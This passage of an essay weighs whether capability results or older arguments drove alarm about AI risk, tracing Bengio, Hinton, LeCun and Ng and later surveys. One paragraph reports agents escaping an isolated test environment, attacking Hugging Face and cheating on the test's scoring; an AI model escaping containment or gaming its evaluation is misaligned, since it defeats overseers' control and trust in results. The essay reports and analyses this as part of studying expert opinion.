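| 80% | 50% | 62% |
| 80% | 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% |

The four-step argument depends on a figure close to the 20% in the top row, which assumes that results alarming enough to frighten Musk would almost certainly have frightened Ng too. The case of the pilot and the passenger is one reason to doubt this. Another is that researchers who were busy, disliked hype, or had been asked by reporters about film robots would have sounded calm whatever triggered the alarm. If calm is equally likely either way, as in the fourth row, it is not evidence about what the trigger was.

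There is a case for the last row, though it may look perverse. Researchers also heard the ideas, at Bostrom's talks and at the Puerto Rico conference. If the ideas were powerful enough to start a public alarm, we might expect them to have alarmed more of the researchers who heard them. Someone who thinks the ideas triggered the alarm can answer that few researchers had read the arguments carefully. That's plausible, but it is the same kind of excuse as saying that researchers were too used to their results to notice how striking they were.

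The historian might not start at even odds. Most of the eminent researchers who plainly feared a catastrophe had taken up the subject before 2012, which might persuade her to start at 70% for ideas. On the 80-and-50 guess, the calm would then raise her confidence to 79%, so most of it would come from the dates.

Another reason to think calm about equally likely in both cases is that most of the dismissals were answers to questions about the warnings. The Fusion journalist introduced Ng's remarks as his reaction to Musk and Hawking, and Popular Science asked its researchers about a fear that Musk and Gates had made famous. Someone who says that Musk is exaggerating, or that demons and killer robots are nonsense, may still privately find the captions remarkable, even a little disturbing.

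These dismissals also came after the alarm had started, so they can't show what researchers felt when they first saw the results. Interviews from 2012 or 2013 asking Hinton's or Ng's colleagues whether the new networks worried them would be better evidence. The closest substitute is Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 questionnaire, but nobody had asked the same people the same question in 2011, so we can't tell whether the 2012 result changed their answers.

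### The public wave and the researchers

In the four-step argument, "the alarm" is one event, but what set off the headlines and donations of 2014 may differ from what would worry a neural-network researcher. The researchers' calm is direct evidence only about what worries researchers, and it helps explain the headlines and donations only if the public and the researchers react to the same things.

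Ideas alone had alarmed some outsiders earlier. On 30 August 2011 Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, told a physics conference in Copenhagen that he had no doubt people would soon create an AI superior to themselves, and that he feared it would wipe them out. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post written the next day, records the talk and his wish that more people would think about the risk. The blogger liked him but admitted to knowing little about the topic. The talk took place more than a year before the image-recognition result, which shows that a person could become alarmed without deep learning. It also shows that a rich and articulate person could warn scientists about AI without causing widespread public alarm.

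Bostrom had the same experience over a longer period. "There were all these long years when nobody else seemed to pay attention," he told Khatchadourian, and he wasn't sure whether the neglect or the new interest was more abnormal. The ideas had been available for decades, so their existence alone can't explain why the alarm came in 2014. Something must have changed, either in how the ideas reached people or in what people could see machines doing.

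*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes how Musk came to the subject of AI risk. He met Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and showed him round his rocket factory. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, because machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it.

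If the story is accurate, the best-known of the alarmed outsiders was alarmed by a leading insider's argument, at least a year before DeepMind published its Atari paper. The story calls for some caution, because Isaacson was writing more than a decade later, when both men had become famous for their roles. But part of it has support from 2014, when Musk told CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on AI and was not looking for a return on his investments, as *Worries Musk* quotes him.

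Musk then began to argue about AI with Larry Page, the head of Google. At Musk's birthday party in 2013, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, and accused him of favouring his own species. When Musk heard at the end of that year that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he and a friend tried to raise money to stop the sale. He spent an hour on a call to Hassabis. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he said. The attempt failed. Page agreed to a safety council that included Musk, but it met only once.

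So Google's purchase of DeepMind, rather than the results, may have triggered the alarm, at least for Musk. Fortune (2026) wrote that it scared him so much that he decided to launch a rival company, now called OpenAI, with Sam Altman. The purchase is partly tied to the results, since Google was presumably paying for what DeepMind could do. But a person can fear that one company will control a technology without being startled by any demonstration of it, and Musk's remark about Page was a complaint about ownership.

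Musk blamed the speed of progress. In a longer version of his deleted comment, which Dataconomy printed, he said that he was normally "super pro technology" and had "never raised this issue until recent months". If he had been arguing with Page since 2012, he must have meant that he had not raised it in public. On that reading, an argument made him worried, and then something between early 2012 and the summer of 2014 made him speak publicly. The candidates are the progress he saw at DeepMind, the sale to Google, and Bostrom's book, which he recommended a month after it came out. Musk pointed to progress, but he may have misjudged why he spoke when he did.

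The founders of DeepMind thought that results had changed the public mood. Their essay credited a "string of stunning successes" with improving the climate for ambitious AI research, and said that the tone of newspaper articles had changed. It quoted Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, who said that people used to complain that AI was a failure and now complained, "Isn't it terrible that AI is a success?" This agrees with Bengio's guess that demonstrations had frightened people who remembered science fiction. Neither account is proof, but the insiders who explained the public alarm attributed it to results that had not alarmed them.

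### Russell and Legg

Two statements by AI experts are the most direct evidence on whether results or ideas triggered the alarm, and they seem to support opposite answers. In February 2014, Russell told GiveWell that faster progress had made the subject more urgent and that concern outside the field had risen with it. Legg, however, had been worried since at least 2008.

Russell's remark deserves weight because he made it before the public wave, so he wasn't explaining the wave in hindsight. But he named no result, GiveWell's staff wrote the notes, and he had a reason to stress urgency because he was recommending that people start work. In his account, progress made the danger urgent but did not create it. His argument that nobody knows how to write down human values would have been just as good in 1995, but progress was slow then, and a listener could have replied that there was plenty of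 time.

Legg's early concern shows that a researcher could be worried without the results of 2012–2014, though others may still have needed them. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he was once again leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year. He also expected that within eight years a system would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. A network that sorted photographs in 2012 was roughly on schedule by that forecast, so it gave him no reason to be surprised.

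David McAllester told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years, a concern that did not require a forecast.

When Alexander Kruel interviewed Legg in 2011, Legg said that the main obstacle to work on AI risk was cultural. He expected the subject to stay on the fringe until AI progressed and people began to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within their lifetimes. This is the earliest and clearest case of an insider saying that results would bring the alarm. He made this prediction before the image-recognition result, so hindsight can't have shaped it, and it fits events up to 2015 well.

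Russell and Legg therefore agree more than their dates suggest. Both worried because of an argument about what a very capable machine would do, and both thought other people would listen once progress made such a machine seem near. If they were right, the alarm of 2014 needed both the ideas, which gave people a reason to worry, and the results, which determined when they began to worry. In that case, the results better fit the definition of a trigger as whatever made something start when it did, because the ideas were much older. But Bostrom's book and the sale of DeepMind were also new in 2014, and we can't tell from the calm of Ng and LeCun which of the three mattered most.

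### What should happen if researchers only needed stronger results

If insiders were calm because the results of 2012–2014 did not surprise them, then results that do surprise them should alarm them, which later events can test. Suppose the insider at 10% sees a system do something she had thought 40% likely if human-level AI was near and only 5% likely otherwise. In her 1,000 futures, this happens in 40 of the 100 where human-level AI is near and 45 of the 900 where it is not, so her estimate rises to 47%, a bigger jump than the outsider made over the captions.

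Several researchers had said in advance what they thought machines still couldn't do, which makes it harder to choose a test afterwards to suit the outcome. Bengio had named reading comprehension and learning without labelled examples, and Ng had named good translation. If machines later did these things and both men stayed just as calm, the machines' limits can't have been the main reason for their calm.

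LeCun's calm is harder to interpret because it rested only partly on his belief that human-level AI was far off. That belief should weaken as machines improve. But he also argued that intelligence brings no will to dominate and that competent engineers would build in safeguards, and no demonstration of ability contradicts either claim. He could therefore accept that human-level AI was coming soon and still see no cause for alarm, unless a system resisted its safeguards.

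The timing and the reasons people give would matter as much as the change itself. If a researcher becomes worried within months of a new system and talks about what it can do, that supports the idea that results alarm insiders much more strongly than if the worry follows reading a book or hearing respected colleagues speak up. Anyone could also avoid the test by explaining away the next advance, correctly or not, as Poggio did with the captions.

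If later advances alarmed Bengio, that would show that capability results can alarm insiders. It would remove the main reason to think the earlier results were not alarming to anyone who understood them, but it would not prove that those results had alarmed Musk or Hawking. Legg is a useful control because his forecast was older than any of the famous results, so later advances that arrived on his schedule should hardly have changed his view.

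## How the same researchers reacted to later advances

ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes in ordinary language, tested whether the researchers would stay as calm as they had been in 2015. OpenAI released it in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Both are large language models, networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. The next word is already in the text, so nobody has to label the examples.

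Hinton and Bengio became publicly alarmed in the first half of 2023. LeCun and Ng watched the same systems arrive and stayed calm.

### Bengio's account

Bengio explained his change of mind in August 2023. He writes that for most of his career, which began in 1986, he did not think about harmful uses because his results seemed so far from human abilities. He later read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about misaligned goals, but still thought AI research was on a good course. He believed human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and would probably differ so much from current methods that it was hard to design safeguards for it. Ng had told Fusion much the same.

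When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he calls "completely unexpected, for me and many others". GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to give neural networks. As far as he could tell, its makers had added computing power and data without changing the basic design. He shortened his AI timeline from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, at 90% confidence. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

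Bengio had known Russell's argument for years without being alarmed, but ChatGPT alarmed him within months. That is strong evidence that a capability result can alarm an insider. He thought ChatGPT itself was still far from dangerous, but it made him expect human-level AI sooner, and Russell's argument gave him a reason to fear that. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

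In 2016 Bengio had pointed to three obstacles, which were the need for labelled examples, poor reading comprehension, and self-improvement that was slow and narrow. Language models removed the first obstacle and most of the second, and the third has weakened too. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes experimental systems that propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at improving themselves, though these results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration. Bengio changed his mind when the obstacles he had named weakened or disappeared, which suggests that they were his real reasons for calm. In September 2026 he and Hinton, with others, published a paper on an intelligence explosion, the kind of runaway self-improvement that he had told Knight nobody was building.

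The change in 2023 may have been less sudden than Bengio remembers. According to a later reply in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, the doctoral student in his laboratory reported in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, that Bengio's views had shifted. The student did not say why, and since the comment also covered LeCun and Ng, it probably meant a friendlier attitude to safety research rather than fear. Asked about six years later whether prominent researchers had moved further, the student answered that progress had continued at about the expected rate, or a bit faster, and that GPT-3, a 2020 predecessor of ChatGPT, had helped "somewhat". Bengio himself says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade.

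### Hinton's account

Hinton's views changed less, because in 2015 he already doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine. At the time, he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

His reason was that digital intelligence may have an advantage over ours because of its hardware. The University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* reports his worry that systems like ChatGPT and Google's PaLM may have such an advantage. Bengio relays the hardware argument from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May. Computers calculate exactly, so copies of one network can learn different things on different machines and then share what they have learned, while people share knowledge mostly by talking, at about 39 bits per second.

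Suppose a network has a trillion weights of 16 bits each. Sending them at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years, while a link that carries 10 billion bits per second would need less than half an hour. A network that learned no better than a person could therefore pool the experience of thousands of copies. Hinton concluded that machines built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman. (The calculation covers knowledge that some copy already has. It doesn't show how much better the pooled network would be at planning or invention.)

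These figures were all known before 2023. Anyone could have compared speech with a computer network in 2015, when Hinton still gave 2070 as his earliest date, so the language models presumably made the comparison seem urgent to him.

By June 2024, when he gave an interview for a history of AI at the University of Edinburgh, he had also adopted a more exact argument about control, which Omohundro and Bostrom had made years before. He said that an agent that can set its own sub-goals will soon want more control, because control makes everything else easier. He thought it "improbable, but maybe possible" that people could keep superintelligent beings under control. He had concentrated on this danger in public because people already recognised the other dangers, while many called this one science fiction and said language models were "stochastic parrots" that understood nothing.

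In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary audience in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", and he has compared the present course to Russian roulette.

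In May 2023 both men signed a one-sentence public statement, which called on the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the podcast Obsolete, their names came first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading laboratories. Hassabis, Legg, Russell and Sutskever also signed, but LeCun and Ng did not. The 2015 open letter had mentioned only "potential pitfalls", so signing the 2023 statement is much stronger evidence of concern, although someone who put the risk at 1% could also have signed. Legg and Russell had already been worried for years, so their signatures don't show a change of mind.

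### LeCun and Ng

In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun too said that the performance of language models had surprised people in the field, "including me". But he thought that making them bigger and training them on more data would not produce human-level intelligence. He called them "an off-ramp" on the highway to truly intelligent machines. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

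LeCun also kept his older arguments. He told TIME that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, and gave the example of orangutans, which are clever but not social and have no desire to rule anybody. Mogg, in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*, reports that LeCun said an advanced system would run in a data centre "with an off switch" and called the idea that it might escape "just preposterously ridiculous". LeCun proposed building in objectives that a machine could not violate while carrying out a task. He thought choosing them would be somewhat like writing laws, and easier than people made out.

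LeCun compared making AI safe with making jet airliners safe, which took decades of careful engineering. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during this process of trial and error. Aviation could continue despite its errors because each crash killed only the people on board or nearby. Legislators can likewise close a loophole after someone has used it. In 2016, LeCun and Russell had disagreed about whether people would get that second chance with a superintelligent machine.

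In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and attacked the company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The agents were trying to raise their score and needed no will to dominate. LeCun had expected competent engineers to prevent such behaviour. In his defence, the test had asked the agents to hack, and people did not permanently lose control of them.

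Ng dismissed the risk without claiming that the models lacked understanding. In June 2023 he discussed the danger with Hinton and reported that they both thought the models understood the world. A few weeks earlier he had written that the existential risks he had in mind were pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that AI would help to deal with them. At the end of the year he described in his newsletter how he had given GPT-4 a command it could use that would supposedly start a nuclear war. He told it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that people were the main cause of them. However he phrased the request, GPT-4 never used the command and suggested measures such as a publicity campaign.

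Unlike the remark about Mars, this was at least an experiment. It counts against the crudest version of the fear, in which a machine picks the deadliest means because it lacks common sense. It can't show how a much more capable system would behave if it could gain by getting round its makers. Ng still thought such a system was a long way off. In July 2025 he told an audience at Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, that general AI was overhyped and that for a long time there would be many things people could do that AI could not.

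### Why the same systems moved two of the four

To become alarmed, a researcher has to believe both that very capable machines may come soon and that people may be unable to control them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were evidence mostly about the first belief.

Suppose two researchers both raise their estimate of human-level AI within 20 years from 10% to 50%. One thinks there is a 40% chance that people would lose control of it with catastrophic results, so her estimate of a catastrophe rises from 4% to 20%. The other puts that chance at 1%, so his estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Both estimates rise fivefold, but only the first researcher has much reason to change her life.

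Hinton was in the first researcher's position in 2015, and Bengio had come closer to it by reading Russell. LeCun resembles the second researcher, and he also changed his timeline less, from "another few decades" in 2016 to years, if not decades, by 2023. He explained his difference with Hinton in a similar way. He told TIME that Hinton thinks language models are smarter than LeCun believes they are, and is more optimistic that they might lead to human-level AI, so Hinton realised "all of a sudden" that he had to worry. LeCun thought Hinton was wrong about both the models and the danger, but he did not doubt that a capability result had changed Hinton's mind.

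The explanation is less certain for Ng. He endorsed long-term safety research in 2015 and later agreed with Hinton that the models understand, but since 2015 he has said little publicly about what would happen if a machine cleverer than people pursued a badly chosen goal. He may have rejected the argument about control, or he may never have needed to consider it because he thought such machines were far off.

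### Other things that changed between 2015 and 2023

Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023, just before he began giving warnings. Mogg reports that he left to speak more freely, while Hinton told his Edinburgh interviewer that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn. If Google had kept him quiet, the timing of his warnings would reflect when he became free to speak rather than when he became worried. But in 2015, when he already worked half-time for Google, he said in front of a New Yorker journalist that he was in the hopeless camp, so the job can't have silenced him completely.

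Bengio had no such employer to leave. LeCun admitted to TIME that working at Meta (formerly Facebook) influenced his opinion "to some extent". He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start his own company, and he remained as critical of language models as before. But his new company pursues a different approach to AI, so he still has a commercial reason to dismiss them.

The arguments had also had eight more years to spread, and people with more standing in the field were making them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Vael Gates's interviews with around 100 AI experts, who preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical material. A book by Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, would then persuade them more than one by Bostrom. Bengio's experience only partly fits this, since he found Russell's argument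 sound and still did nothing about it.

Fears about AI had also become more respectable. By May 2023 a researcher could voice them alongside several chief executives and look much less foolish than in 2014. This can explain many of the later signatures better than Bengio's, because he had already signed the March 2023 letter, which asked for more caution about systems stronger than GPT-4, before Hinton left Google. But Bengio later relied on Hinton's argument about digital hardware, so their changes of mind should count as somewhat less than two independent pieces of evidence.

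The remaining problem is that memory may distort these accounts. By August 2023 Bengio was a prominent advocate of caution, and people who change sides tend to describe the change as sharper than it was. He says that it is painful to think one's work may have been destructive, and that before 2023 he was "somehow looking the other way". If so, he had already partly understood the danger, and ChatGPT made it impossible to ignore. But interviews from 2015 and 2016 confirm what he and Hinton then believed about the state of the technology. The claim that these particular systems changed their minds is the only part that rests only on their later accounts.

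### What larger numbers of researchers reported

Surveys avoid some of these difficulties, because the answers are anonymous and were given at the time. Katja Grace led the same survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 2,778 researchers answered the 2023 round. Grace's team collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, when the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*.

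| Year of survey | Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median chance of extinction or similar loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome, a different question) |
| 2022 | 2059 | – |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

The expected date moved by two years between the 2016 and 2022 survey rounds, and then by twelve between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two rounds. The larger shift is strong evidence that capability results can surprise people who work in the field.

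Their fears changed much less. The 2023 question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In 2024 the mean was 18.3%. The median doubled to 10%, but a small shift in opinion can double the median because people answer such questions in round numbers. If 49 researchers in 100 say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median is about 5%, and it becomes 10% if two of the rest raise their answers to 10%. The share that gave at least 10% was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024 across three wordings together.

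The dates also need caution. When researchers in 2024 were asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer to a question that sounds nearly the same. Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses, had a response rate of 10%, and used 1,580 answers. The 2016 survey, which covered two conferences, had a response rate of 21%.

Opinion about what to do has shifted in some respects. In 2024, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, up from 48% in 2016. Asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now and 34% chose slower. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also cites, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question.

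Many researchers therefore put the chance of a disaster at one in ten and carry on. A recollection by Leo Szilard in Bengio's essay may help explain why. Szilard said that in 1939 he and Enrico Fermi both thought a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and that Fermi put the chance at about 10%. Fermi thought the conservative response was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Scientists are trained in Fermi's kind of caution, which keeps them from claiming too much but is a poor guide to a risk of this size.

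### Whether the closest are now the more alarmed

In 2026 the loudest warnings came from inside the companies that build the most capable systems. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Jacob Coxon resigned after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he worked on the initial training of large models. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his claim that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he gave this as a personal view and called the risk from present models low.

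Others gave higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulated or slowed the work.

These people are much closer to the technology than Hawking or Gates were, and Coxon had built the systems he was warning about. The 2015 remark that those who see no problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence" is plainly no longer true. But this doesn't show that people are now more alarmed the closer they are to the technology. Hubinger's job is to work on this danger, and people who worry about it apply for such jobs. Palisade Research, a non-profit that published interviews with twelve current and former laboratory employees, says it found them through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The 1,100 signatures are hard to interpret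 without knowing how many employees declined, and the employees who signed may not all be researchers.

Coxon wrote that the stakes were well understood at Anthropic, but that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" them. Both companies trained much the same kind of models, so something besides closeness to the results must explain the difference, perhaps whom each company hires and what its staff talk about. He also said that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Russell had said something similar about senior researchers in 2014, and both claims are hard to check.

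Opinion looks more divided in a more deliberately chosen sample. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from the top companies and from universities, chosen for their variety of opinion. They disagreed about the risks, the dates and whether an intelligence explosion was possible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers in early October 2026, a small sample that may not be representative. Of these, 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% thought it somewhat plausible. But 52% thought that general AI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, which is close to LeCun's position.

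Researchers are still more optimistic about AI overall than the public is. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. Grace's survey probably underrepresents employees of the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences she draws her sample from. Nobody has asked a random sample of those employees her questions.
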